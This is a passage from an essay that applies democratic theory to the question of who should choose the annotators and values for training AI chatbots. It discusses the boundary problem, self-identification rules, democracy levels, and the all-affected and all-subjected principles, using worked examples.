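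Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for this kind of mismatch between a company's public account and its actual process. The danger is what he calls responsibility laundering. If a chatbot's advice does harm, the company can point to the experts or representatives whose judgment it claims to have respected, even though it kept most of the control. InstructGPT is a poor example because its researchers openly wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The charge would be more serious against a company that advertised public input but screened its annotators for agreement.

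One way to avoid the conflict is to have annotators apply somebody else's judgment in place of the designers'. For example, a representative panel could write principles for a language model to apply as the annotator. The boundary problem would then be about who sits on the panel.

Coyne recommends separate training processes for different questions. He would use extension for style, factual evidence for medication doses, evidence about opinion for offensive song lyrics, and authority for political controversies. This is better than asking one pool to do everything, but someone still has to sort the questions. The smacking comparison is partly about psychology and partly about parents' rights, so whoever classifies it also decides whose views count. Coyne accepts that when the separate processes conflict, the same choice among his three models comes up again.

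### Democratic and expert justification

Where the designers have no special right to decide, they could hand the decision to the public or to experts in ethics and related fields. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the case for each. They treat preference training as a technique for putting standards into a model. Either group could supply the comparisons, so the technique leaves open who should choose the standards. They are answering Schuster and Kilov (2025), who argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that preference training and similar methods provide neither good enough evidence nor political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree. If Steingrüber and Baum are right, a bigger or more varied annotator pool doesn't by itself make the process democratic.

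The democratic case starts from moral disagreement. Nobody can prove which standards are correct, so a developer needs some other justification for imposing them, and giving everyone affected a say might provide it. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument is strongest when applied to coercion. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If that assistant has become the standard way to shop, its designers are restricting what people can do based on values those people may reject. To justify democratic control on these grounds, its supporters must show that such coercion is possible, that it would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it.

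Supporters can also argue that the public would make better decisions, because people may know their own interests better than experts do, and experts have biases of their own. The jury theorem gives this argument limited support. It applies equally well to a jury of experts alone, and it assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from doubt about such answers.

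The best reply on behalf of experts is that coercion depends on the lack of alternatives. If several assistants with different values are available, a customer who wants meat can use another one, just as a customer of a vegan supermarket can shop elsewhere. Experts also have methods for acting under moral uncertainty, such as scoring each option under several moral theories and weighting the scores by each theory's plausibility. Suppose a theory with 60% plausibility gives answer A 5 points and answer B 4, while a theory with 40% plausibility gives A 2 and B 6. The weighted totals are 3.8 for A and 4.8 for B, so B wins even though A scores higher under the more plausible theory. Experts would still have to defend the scores, the weights and the method itself.

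Democratic procedures themselves need a defence, because people who disagree about values may also disagree about what makes a vote fair, and the few principles that everyone accepts may be too vague to guide a model. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. It also objects that a model aligned to "aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to sample. This second objection is a reason not to call an ordinary annotator pool democratic, but it does not weaken the case for a properly chosen one.

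Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgment with public input and safeguards against AI monopolies. Competition between assistants would greatly help users who dislike one company's values, but it would do little for the child in the smacking example, who has no say in which chatbot the parent consults.

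## The democratic boundary problem and the developer's choice of pool

If the public should decide what a chatbot tells a parent about smacking, someone has to settle who counts as the public. A democrat who wants to put that question to a vote too still needs someone to choose the voters first.

The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". Most theorists of democracy had not addressed this question. Joseph Schumpeter, for example, defined democracy as a system in which individuals gain power by competing for the people's vote, without saying who the people are. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the question. Frederick Whelan examined it fully in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) and reached a pessimistic conclusion.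 The philosopher Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, retells this history and tries to show that Whelan was wrong.

### The regress

Whelan's argument runs as follows:

1. A group's decision is legitimate only if the right people took part.
2. Someone has to decide who the right people are, and that decision often settles the outcome.
3. This earlier decision is also legitimate only if the right people made it democratically.
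4. So a still earlier group must have chosen those people, and so on without end.

Stockholm once held a referendum on congestion charges in which only the city's residents could vote. Many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too, an objection that counting the votes accurately could not resolve.

Northern Ireland shows why another vote may not help. A Unionist might accept a referendum across the United Kingdom or in Northern Ireland alone, but an Irish nationalist would call both boundaries arbitrary. Both can be sincere democrats, but they can't settle the dispute with a referendum on who should vote, because they would also disagree about who should vote in that referendum.

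Whelan concluded that democracy cannot settle disputes about its own boundaries. It is a method groups use to make decisions, so a group must exist before anyone can use it. He hoped that admitting this would moderate some of the grander claims made for democracy.

A developer that wants to choose its annotators democratically runs into the same difficulty. It could ask its current contractors, its users or the residents of some country whom to recruit, but it would have chosen that group itself. In practice the regress is short, and for InstructGPT it ended with the OpenAI researchers who set the screening test, who had not been elected to that role.

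Some chains of votes about votes are harmless. Arrhenius describes three people choosing between two outcomes, where two of them gain one unit from the first outcome and the third gains one unit from the second. Each person's vote affects the other two, so they might claim a say in it. But if the three hold a vote on that, the same people have the same amounts at stake, so they face the original choice again. Whelan's regress is harder to dismiss because the set of people can change at every step.

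### Replies to the regress

Arrhenius denies that anyone has to vote on who belongs. He distinguishes democracy as a decision method, a practical means to some goal, from democracy as an ideal worth pursuing in itself. If a society uses voting because it promotes welfare, it should distribute votes in whatever way best promotes welfare. If democracy is instead an ideal of fairly distributed power, he proposes the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Finding out whom a decision affects requires a theory of which interests matter and evidence about consequences. Arrhenius compares this with utilitarianism. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that maximises well-being, but they don't think this principle also determines what well-being is.

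Who should be included in a democratic decision can depend on why democracy is valuable. Some theorists value democracy because it tends to produce correct decisions. Arrhenius points out that, on their view, people should be included if they are competent, whether or not the decision affects them. Coyne's evidence model differs from his authority model in the same way. In *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen also link inclusion to the reasons for valuing democracy. They compare this to equality, where we can't say in what respect people should be equal without knowing what makes them equals.

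This reply lets a developer's critics argue, without first organising a vote, that a pool leaves out people who belong in it, given the developer's own stated purpose. But knowing what would make a pool right doesn't settle who has the power to judge whether a particular pool meets that standard. Two developers could both want to distribute influence fairly and still disagree about whether a tenant who receives a chatbot-drafted eviction letter has enough at stake to belong in the pool.

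Arrhenius accepts that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as being affected. He suggests that everyone could vote on that one question, which is impossible in practice but might serve as an ideal to approximate. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), he had written that the regress has an obvious end, when everybody is included. He later withdrew this claim because nothing guarantees that the group grows at each step.

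*Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter in a book on democratic inclusion, argues against any general test of who should decide, using the example of a university department hiring a lecturer. The whole department could vote, or a committee could decide, with or without outside experts. The best choice depends on the department and on what serves teaching and research. Nobody thinks the candidates should vote, although they have more at stake than almost anyone.

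The chapter's author, an Italian who lived in Britain at the time of the Brexit referendum, resented having no vote in it more than having none in the 2016 US presidential election, although the American result probably mattered more. The author's reasons are that Britain could easily have given long-term EU residents a vote, and that they had moved there on an understanding that Britain was now changing without their say. People who have come to rely on a chatbot might make a similar complaint when its developer changes how it behaves, since they also have an understanding to appeal to and the developer can easily reach them.

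If the right group varies with the question, a developer needs many pools. Whelan and Dahl both objected that a separate electorate for every decision is unworkable. The objection is weaker for annotation, since a developer can send science questions to scientists, as HelpSteer3-Preference did. But the developer may train a single reward model on all the pools' judgments. Because the model scores every subject with shared parameters, one pool's comparisons can shift the scores on another pool's subject.

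Arash Abizadeh argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that the demos, the group entitled to rule itself, is in principle unbounded. He starts from a version of the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. He argues that a border coerces the people it keeps out as well as those inside, so a state owes both groups a justification.

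Turning someone down for annotation work is not coercion in this sense, though a finished model might restrict what outsiders can do. If Abizadeh's view carries over, a developer has to justify each exclusion to the people it excludes. Anthropic's reason for dropping international MTurk workers, that their data was worse, explains the company's choice but gives people abroad no reason to accept the resulting model's values. Even if the demos is unbounded, billions of people can't all compare answers, so someone still has to choose the languages, the sampling method and the size of the pool.

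A more modest reply is to start with whatever group history has produced and let it correct its own boundary. In referendums, Swiss men refused women the federal vote in 1959 and granted it in 1971. The men had no special right to decide this, but the women they admitted could vote on everything that followed. Arrhenius adds that if only a democratic decision could justify introducing democracy, introducing it in an undemocratic country would always have been unjustified. A developer's unilateral choice of its first pool therefore need not discredit everything that comes later.

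Annotator pools, however, don't last. The Swiss electorate kept its powers from one referendum to the next, whereas a developer can hire different contractors for its next model, and the old ones have no powers to pass on. Only the company persists, and its staff redraw the boundary whenever they like. For a pool to correct itself, the developer would have to make it permanent and give it control over recruitment.

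### Pools that choose their own successors

Suppose a developer does this with a pool of five annotators, some of kind X and the others of kind Y, and the two kinds have different values. A hundred people apply to join, 50 of each kind. The five vote on every applicant in a single round, and each votes only for applicants of their own kind.

| Votes needed to join | Starting with 3 X and 2 Y | Starting with 2 X and 3 Y |
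|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 X, 52 Y | 52 X, 53 Y |
| 3 (a majority) | 53 X, 2 Y | 2 X, 53 Y |
| 5 (unanimity) | 3 X, 2 Y | 2 X, 3 Y |

Under majority rule, a pool that starts at 60% X ends at 96% X, and one that starts at 40% X ends below 4% X. If every X prefers answer a, every Y prefers b, and all annotators judge equally often, the score gap r(a) − r(b) grows from 0.41 to 3.28 in the first pool and falls from −0.41 to −3.28 in the second. Every admission vote satisfies anonymity, since the members could swap ballots without changing the result. The final pools differ because the developer's fifth hire was an X in the first pool and a Y in the second.

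The developer's choice of admission rule also matters. When one vote is enough for admission, both pools are almost evenly split. But the fifth hire can still decide the outcome if the developer reduces each comparison to its majority verdict, because *a* wins 53–52 in one pool and loses 52–53 in the other.

Real annotators wouldn't divide so neatly, and they might vote for people unlike themselves, as Swiss men eventually did. They might also vote tactically. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998) study a society that elects its own new members over a fixed number of rounds. A single vote, rather than a majority, admits a candidate, and nobody leaves. In the simplest version, members gain one point for every round they spend with a friend and lose slightly more than one for every round with an enemy.

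Any member can admit a friend, but waiting may be better because new members vote in later rounds. Suppose Ana likes Ben, and Ben likes two people whom Ana dislikes. If she admits Ben with two rounds left, she earns a point for him in each round, but in the second round he admits his two friends and her total drops just below zero. If she waits until the last round, Ben has no time to admit anyone, and she finishes with one point.

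Members may even vote to admit someone they dislike. In an example with four rounds, a founder has five friends, each of whom wants to bring in one colleague. The colleagues all like Dora, and Dora likes only Ed. The founder dislikes Dora, Ed and the colleagues, but admits Ed at the start. Since Ed is already a member, Dora can do no further damage by bringing him in, so the colleagues would admit her as soon as they could. The five friends dislike Dora, so they keep their colleagues out until the last round. The founder scores about 11 points this way, compared with about 4 for admitting only the five friends at the start.

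Members of a permanent annotator panel could face similar incentives. They might choose recruits based on how those recruits would vote on later applicants, rather than on how well they judge answers. Crowdworkers who never meet are less likely to plan so far ahead.

Barberà and colleagues fix both the founders and the list of candidates in advance, so they don't try to solve the boundary problem. They also adapt the Pareto criterion to compare outcomes only for the people who are voters at each stage, so an outcome can pass however badly it suits the candidates left out.

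### Axioms for deciding who belongs

Another approach is to treat membership as the thing people vote on and ask which rules are reasonable. Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein did this in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), where a J is a member of any group whose boundaries people might dispute, such as a nationality or a profession. Everyone in a fixed society lists the people they regard as Js, and a rule turns the lists into a single group. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, set out the five axioms that Kasher and Rubinstein used:

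- **Consensus:** a person on everyone's list is in, and a person on nobody's list is out.
- **Symmetry:** the rule treats people differently only because of what the lists contain.
- **Monotonicity:** extra support never costs a person their membership.
- **Independence:** roughly, opinions about other people don't affect whether Ana is in.
- **Liberal principle:** if anyone lists themselves, the group can't be empty, and if anyone leaves themselves out, it can't include everyone.

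Only one rule satisfies all five axioms, and it includes exactly those people who list themselves. Sung and Dimitrov showed that three of the axioms are enough to prove this.

Kasher and Rubinstein also found that if the group must include somebody and exclude somebody, then under any rule that satisfies consensus and independence, one person's list always decides who belongs. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*. This impossibility result does not apply to the self-identification rule, because that rule can admit everyone or no one.

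In *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, Miller derives the self-identification rule differently, from anonymity and two axioms on combining questions. Suppose a developer wants annotators who are both local and experienced, and three people judge whether Ben qualifies. Ana thinks he is both, Ben thinks he is only local, and Chloe thinks he is only experienced. A majority calls him local and a majority calls him experienced, but a majority also denies that he is both. Relying on Ben's own answers avoids this contradiction.

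A developer could apply the rule by admitting anyone who considers themselves affected by its chatbot. The advantage is that no earlier group would have to vote on the applicants. But an open invitation favours people with spare time, and an organised campaign could flood the pool. The rule also works only for people who already belong to the society in question.

Suppose that society is Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana lists herself and Ben, Ben lists only himself, and Chloe lists herself and Ana. Under majority rule, the group is Ana and Ben. A fourth person, Dev, has no list, and nobody can put him on theirs. If he joins the society and lists himself and Chloe, then Ana, Ben and Chloe each have two votes out of four and Dev has one. Nobody has a majority, so the group is empty. Self-identification is more stable, since the other three stay in and Dev joins them, but someone still has to let Dev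 submit a list before the axioms apply.

### Handing the choice to an outside body

A developer could leave recruitment to an independent panel. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power such an arrangement transfers. Their Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5, and the scale takes some inspiration from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Applied to the choice of annotators, they would look like this:

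| Level | Who chooses the annotators |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer alone |
| L1 | The developer, after hearing a panel's advice |
| L2 | A panel, unless the developer amends or vetoes its plan under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | A panel, whose plan binds the developer if it is feasible |
| L4 | As L3, with a new process starting automatically under set conditions, such as before each new model |
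| L5 | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how these processes run |

Most current practice is near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a model, and Ovadya and colleagues say this is arguably L1. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results. Ovadya and colleagues put the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, though Meta didn't design the board to be democratically representative. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company, so they are L1.

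None of these levels specifies whom a panel should represent. In the processes that Ovadya and colleagues mainly discuss, someone first supplies a question and a "constituent population". A representative part of that population, usually chosen by lottery, then answers the question. Their checklist for judging a process includes how well it represents this population. A panel could meet that criterion by representing Americans well, even if it were choosing annotators for a chatbot used mainly in India. Arrhenius found the same gap in an older measure by the legal theorist Alf Ross, who graded democracies partly by the share of "the people" allowed to vote.

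Ovadya and colleagues give some guidance on affected outsiders. Their checklist covers whether a process draws on information from the people it affects most. They also see a stronger moral case for giving up power when a decision harms third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The tenant with the eviction letter fits the first two conditions. A developer that accepts this reasoning should be reluctant to let its users alone represent the public.

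An L5 body comes closest to a group that can correct its own boundary, because it lasts and could revise the population for later panels. Someone still has to appoint its first members, but the developer needn't do this alone. Several outside organisations could nominate them, and the body could hear complaints from people it leaves out. It could also let a minority of its members admit a new group, which would prevent the lock-in of the X and Y pools but allow the tactics that Barberà and colleagues describe.

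Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels too early can bind an organisation to a poorly made decision. A badly chosen population can lead to such a decision. If an L1 panel of homeowners draws up a recruitment plan that ignores tenants, the developer can add tenants itself, but at L3 it would have to carry out the plan as written.

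## People affected by a system they do not use

To decide whether tenants belong in an annotator pool, a panel needs a criterion for membership. Besides the all-affected and all-subjected principles, democratic theorists have proposed an affinity principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. In *Who Should Decide?*, the political philosopher Laura Valentini states all three strictly, so that *all and only* the people who are affected, subjected or tied together in this way should have a say. A pool can therefore fail by leaving out people who belong or by including people who don't.

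Robert Dahl's version of the all-affected principle covered only governments. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe how other theorists have extended it to companies, charities and individuals, and how they disagree about whether every interest counts or only important ones. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to AI, claiming that every individual and community affected by AI is entitled to help shape and govern it.

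*The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, by González-Ricoy and Magaña, distinguishes two readings of subjection. On the legal reading, people are subject to a rule if it formally purports to bind them, whether or not anyone can enforce it. On the practical reading, they are subject to it if someone can coerce them into obeying, for example by threatening to fire them.

### Five people and one decision

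Suppose an American developer is deciding whether its model may guess at private facts about a named person, such as their health or honesty, from scraps of information. Five people might want a say:

- A subscriber in Mumbai pays to use the model as a chatbot.
- An applicant in Ohio wants a warehouse job. The employer's screening software runs on the model, and she has a two-year gap in her CV.
- A nanny in Madrid has an interview with a parent, who asks the chatbot whether she sounds reliable.
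- A coffee farmer lives in a country where the developer offers no service.
- An annotator in Nairobi compares answers for the developer on contract. She never uses the model, and nobody ever asks it about her.

The affinity principle needs a named group, so suppose the developer treats Americans as its public and only the applicant is American.

| | All-affected | All-subjected | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
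| Subscriber | In | Doubtful | Out |
| Applicant | In | Out | In |
| Nanny | In | Out | Out |
| Farmer | In if the guesses reach him | Out | Out |
| Annotator | Out | In, through her work | Out |

A foreign buyer can ask the model whether a farmer is a reliable supplier, even if the farmer has no account. The model can therefore affect people in a country where nobody can use it.

It is doubtful whether the all-subjected principle includes the subscriber, because he is a customer. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, argues that under a sales contract a company can demand only the price from its customers, so its decisions affect them without subjecting them. This argument applies less clearly to a subscription if the developer can rewrite the terms of use, though the subscriber can cancel. The applicant has to follow the employer's instructions, but the developer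 gives her none.

Annotators take instructions from the developer. González-Ricoy and Magaña argue that contractors who work much as employees do, such as those at Uber, are subject to the company on both readings, whatever their contracts call them. Their argument applies better to someone who annotates full-time for one developer than to someone who does an occasional task.

The all-subjected principle therefore includes the annotator, the one person the model does not affect, and excludes the applicant who may be denied a job because of it. González-Ricoy and Magaña are discussing final authority over a company, which includes the design of its products. This answers the objection that the annotator should have a say only in the rules about her work because she is subject only to those.

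The affinity principle selects the applicant for a reason unrelated to her CV. Valentini thinks shared identity is irrelevant to whether someone is entitled to a say, although the trust that comes with it may help democratic institutions work. In annotation, a shared language or culture can help people understand a prompt, which is a reason to think they would judge it well, but not that they have a right to judge it.

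### Rejected suitors and rejected applicants

The all-affected principle gives the most intuitive results here, but it seems to include too many people in other cases. Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband may deeply affect the suitors she turns down, yet they should have no say in it.

Defenders of the all-affected principle usually reply that it applies only within the limits of people's rights. A woman has a right to choose her husband, for example, and a university has a right to choose its staff. Valentini doesn't think this rescues the principle, because a small hiring committee can be acceptable even though its choice affects the whole department. Something other than affectedness must explain why the committee is acceptable.

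Stehr has a different reply, which matters more for developers. A person's right to run her own life protects her choice of husband. Stehr argues that companies have no such right, so they have to justify their decisions to outsiders sooner than individuals do. Nozick's example also concerns a single choice, whereas the applicant wants a say in a general rule that the model will apply to everyone it screens, including her, rather than a vote on whom the warehouse hires.

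González-Ricoy and Magaña still find the principle too broad for companies. If a workers' cooperative chooses another trading partner, the rejected firm may lose a lot of money without gaining any right to take part in the choice. They consider a narrower version that includes all and only those a decision affects *objectionably*.

The narrower principle gives the applicant a say if she loses the job because the model guessed from the gap in her CV that she had been ill, but not if she loses it to a stronger candidate, because then nobody has wronged her. However, the developer must decide whether such guesses are objectionable before it knows who may help decide whether to allow them. A developer that considers the guesses fair would leave her out. The principle would also exclude the subscriber, who loses only some convenience if the model refuses to guess, although developers now listen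 to paying users more than to almost anyone else.

### Effects that depend on the decision

Suppose the developer is also deciding whether to launch in the farmer's country. If it launches, the decision affects people there, so they should have had a say. If it stays out, it can argue that nothing has changed for them, so they never had a claim to take part. The developer can't tell whom to consult until it has decided, and deciding not to launch would excuse its failure to consult people there.

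Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) addresses this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision could affect. The farmer then counts in both cases, because staying out denies him something he could have had. But each new option on the agenda can bring in more people. Fung and Gray report that Goodin concludes everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them.

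Stehr reaches a similar conclusion for large companies, whose emissions alone can affect people everywhere. He treats the worldwide electorate as an ideal to approximate. A company could let smaller groups settle particular matters, but the whole electorate would still have to help set the agenda.

With such a large electorate, people with nothing at stake might outvote those with a great deal at stake. Stehr's example is a carmaker whose workers in other countries vote on shifts at its Hungarian factory. He replies that people with no interest in the outcome would abstain or vote at random, so they would seldom change it. If they did have a preference, that would itself be an interest and entitle them to vote.

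The arithmetic supports him if the votes really are random. When 10,000 people vote by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of the margin between the two sides is 100 votes. If 200 other people all vote the same way, their side wins about 98% of the time.

Annotators don't fit this assumption well. They are paid to choose, so they can't easily abstain, and people with no stake in an answer can still share a taste for confident ones. Suppose each of the 10,000 has a 52% chance of wanting the model to guess, and the other 200 all want it to refuse. The 200 now win only about 2% of the time. Stehr could say that a taste for confident answers is also an interest, but if everyone with an interest gets one vote, a slight preference about tone counts as much as the nanny's job.

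### Influence in proportion to stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Nobody then has to draw a sharp line between affected and unaffected people, since someone with a tiny stake gets very little influence. A worldwide electorate also becomes less alarming, because most people would have almost no weight on most questions.

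Suppose that if the model guesses, 90 subscribers each gain one unit and ten people they ask about each lose 20. Guessing wins 90 to 10 if each person has one vote, but loses 90 to 200 if votes are weighted by stakes. If the developer used these votes as comparisons to train a reward model that could give each answer any score, the weighting would change the score for guessing minus the score for not guessing from ln(90/10), about 2.20, to ln(90/200), about −0.80.

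If people choose between two options and vote in their own interests, correctly weighted votes always select the option with the greater total benefit. Each weighted vote equals what the voter stands to gain, so counting the votes adds up the gains on each side.

The vote is still useful because it is often easier to tell how much someone has at stake than which side they are on. A developer that knew everyone's gains and losses could add them up without a vote. An answer about the nanny's reliability obviously matters to her, but the developer may not know whether she would prefer a guess or a refusal. She might prefer a guess if she has glowing reviews online and thinks a refusal would make the parent suspicious.

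Estimating the stakes is harder than doing the sum. Dahl worried that people who pay more tax could claim more votes because the decision affects more of their money. One could answer that a given amount of money matters less to a rich person, but whoever sets the weights then has to judge whose losses hurt more. An annotator's stake would also change from prompt to prompt. Stake-based weights also violate anonymity, because the result can change if a subscriber and a nanny swap preferences. Defenders can accept this because, on the view Fung and Gray describe, weighting by stakes treats people as moral equals even though their votes count unequally.

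Rough versions of the idea already exist. Fung and Gray mention parent–teacher associations, which normally admit a school's parents and teachers and exclude the rest of the neighbourhood. A developer could likewise recruit people who have recently applied for jobs to judge how a model describes job applicants. The developer would not need to quantify anyone's stake, but would still have to decide which prompts to give each group.

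### Interests that count without a vote

The nanny's interests could also count without her voting or comparing any answers. Valentini separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it and what they should decide. If Marc is giving his own money to charity, he should be the one to choose, and he should consider what each charity tries to achieve and how well it does so. Several charities may be good choices, but a corrupt one would be a bad choice. The people the charities help have a great deal at stake, and Marc should think about them, but this doesn't give them a vote on his money.

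Valentini finds affectedness more useful for working out how to decide than who should decide. Even then, not every affected interest should count. A hiring committee should treat candidates fairly and professionally, but it shouldn't appoint someone because she needs the job most. Similarly, a developer designing the model should take into account the warehouse applicant's interest in being free from guesses about her health, but not her interest in getting this particular job.

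Valentini also rejects the all-subjected principle as a general answer to who should decide. Teachers set exams without giving their pupils a vote, and a householder may have the police keep out an intruder who had no part in the decision. Offering people a vote doesn't always give a decision authority over them either. In one of her examples, a neighbourhood holds a referendum and adopts an expensive scheme to beautify its streets, but a resident with no interest in the scheme doesn't vote. Valentini thinks the mere chance to vote doesn't oblige the resident to contribute. By the same reasoning, a developer that invites public comments on its model can't assume everyone who ignored the invitation has accepted the result.

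Valentini therefore holds that who should decide depends on the purpose of each activity. She treats democracy as a family of institutions that serve values such as equality and stability in the right conditions, rather than as an ultimate value.

Valentini's argument works well against anyone who wants to decide who belongs in an annotator pool from a definition alone. But it also gives a developer considerable freedom to name whichever purpose suits the pool it already has. Outsiders can object more easily if they can appeal to a general principle, even an imperfect one. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire, which would survive Valentini's criticism. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, someone should investigate, and the remedy may be something other than a vote.

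The developer of a model that guesses about people could tell annotators to consider the person in the question as well as the user. But annotators have only the text in front of them, so they can't see whether the parent cancelled the interview or whether the guess was true. A developer could interview nannies and job applicants to find out how such answers affect them, then write instructions based on what it learned. This would supply evidence that annotators lack, but the developer would still decide how much weight to give it, and could easily put the user's interests first. OpenAI's instructions for the InstructGPT training data, for example, put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness.

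### Who should govern the company

The developer is free to set those weights because it controls its own company, and political theorists disagree about who should have that control. Stehr argues that the usual reasons for workplace democracy, in which workers have democratic control over their managers, also apply to many outsiders. A laboratory technician takes assignments from a superior but has some protection under a labour contract. The owner of a small metal workshop may depend on one large customer that can cancel orders at short notice. If unequal relationships justify giving the technician a vote, they seem to justify giving the workshop owner one too.

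He prefers the all-affected principle because companies exercise much of their power without giving anyone orders. A steel factory that keeps its gates open for ventilation disturbs its neighbours, though none of its rules bind them. Apple had no authority over the Irish government but still secured an enormous tax break. The nanny is in a similar position to the factory's neighbours, because the developer can affect her life without having any formal relationship with her.

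Taken strictly, the principle would also give a developer's competitors a say in how it trains its models. Stehr accepts that this would suspend market competition. A global forum of everyone affected could vote to restore it, but no such forum exists, so he considers the power companies now exercise through global markets deeply undemocratic. In practice, he would allow compensation for minor effects and regulation where voting is unworkable. He admits that compensation is hard to price. It is unclear how much a manufacturer owes someone whose favourite breakfast cereal it discontinues, let alone how much money a right to have a say is worth.

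González-Ricoy and Magaña reject the global forum. If men and women together voted to disenfranchise women, the resulting electorate would not be democratic, and they think the same holds for a vote that excludes competitors from a company's decisions. They start instead from the reason for wanting a company to be democratic, which they take to be restraining objectionable uses of its power while keeping production efficient.

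On that basis, they give workers a special claim. Fumes from a badly run incinerator can harm both its workers and its neighbours, but the company also sets the workers' goals for the whole working day. It needs this open-ended authority to produce more efficiently than separate contractors could, so the law can't simply take it away, and a vote helps protect workers from its abuse. Pollution limits, product safety rules and competition law can often protect outsiders better than a vote could. Giving outsiders final authority over the company would slow agreement, and it would give managers more conflicting goals and make them harder to hold to account.

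For the five people in the example, this would probably mean a vote for the annotator and legal protection for the applicant. Whether legal protection alone is enough for the applicant depends on the law. Stehr points out that German carmakers blocked stricter European emission rules despite having no formal power over their government. A developer might similarly lobby against the rules meant to protect people from its model.

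The efficiency argument is weaker against recruiting outsiders as annotators. González-Ricoy and Magaña discuss final authority over a company and set aside purely advisory roles. Job applicants who join an annotator pool don't get a seat on the company's board, and they don't have to agree with the other annotators, because the training procedure combines everyone's judgments.

Two writers on AI are more sceptical about including outsiders. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues that software crosses borders so easily that the society living under AI is the whole world, which makes it hard to say whom a democratic process should include. In *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026), William Chan argues that employees should have priority. He takes the boundary problem to concern equal rights and responsibilities, so a company that merely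 invites outsiders to test a product doesn't face it. He thinks outsiders whose interests are affected should have a modest voice in research and oversight, but not an equal one. In his view, employees have a stronger claim because they share interests and a culture and work under the company's authority. He also doubts that outsiders need equal power in order to improve decisions or teach the public about AI.

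An annotator hired through an outside vendor doesn't fit easily on either side of this division. She follows the developer's instructions but may share very little of its culture. A shared culture also has both benefits and drawbacks when employees judge a model that affects people unlike themselves, since they may all overlook the same harm.

Chan thinks the main obstacle to ethical AI is that employees who raise concerns have little power against their managers, so he recommends workplace democracy. But he concedes that the staff of a democratic company might unanimously support an unethical product, so he also wants democratic states to control technology companies. State control would help the applicant in Ohio more than the nanny in Madrid. If American voters control an American developer, the nanny depends on the goodwill of a foreign electorate unless her own government can regulate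 the product too.

### Consulting the public through chatbots

Developers can already use their chatbots to ask far more people than any annotator pool could hold. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes using these chatbots for a worldwide consultation on what people want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would combine the replies into a draft constitution for AI within months. Landemore, a political theorist, would prefer a slower process of in-person meetings but doubts that there is enough time for one.

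The companies can reach a very large number of people. Landemore reports more than a billion monthly users for ChatGPT, over 900 million for Google's Gemini and about a billion for Meta AI. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

All these people are users, however. The three big services would together reach at most about 2.9 billion people, a little over a third of the world's population, and only if nobody used more than one of them. The subscriber in Mumbai would receive an invitation. The applicant, the nanny and the annotator would receive one only if they also used a chatbot, and the farmer could take part only through a rival service available in his country.

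Collecting more replies from users would not correct for the absence of non-users. Suppose users make up a third of the population, and 70% of users and 20% of non-users want models to guess about named people. A consultation that only users answered would find about 70% support, whether it received a million replies or a hundred million. Support across the whole population would be about 37%.

Landemore admits that a document based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and which later generations kept and corrected. She also warns that the models could distort the replies. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some models' answers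 were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey.

Her plan has two further stages to correct the first draft. People would first discuss it with one another online, with the help of AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would then feed into a global one that could amend or replace it. The assemblies could reach the farmer, since they could invite people by where they live instead of by which accounts they hold. But they would come last, and only if time allowed, after the users' draft had already shaped the agenda.

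The companies could improve the first stage by changing the questions. Asking people what they want AI to do for them addresses them as users, but the subscriber in Mumbai may also apply for jobs, rent a flat or have a neighbour who asks a chatbot about him. A consultation could ask whether and how someone else's use of AI has affected him. The answers would provide evidence about many of the harms non-users face, though only from people who use chatbots themselves and may be more forgiving of them.

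## Future persons and others who cannot give feedback

Even a global assembly that could find the coffee farmer through his address could not invite someone who will be born in 2060. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that, unlike most other groups, future people cannot defend their interests by taking part in politics or markets.

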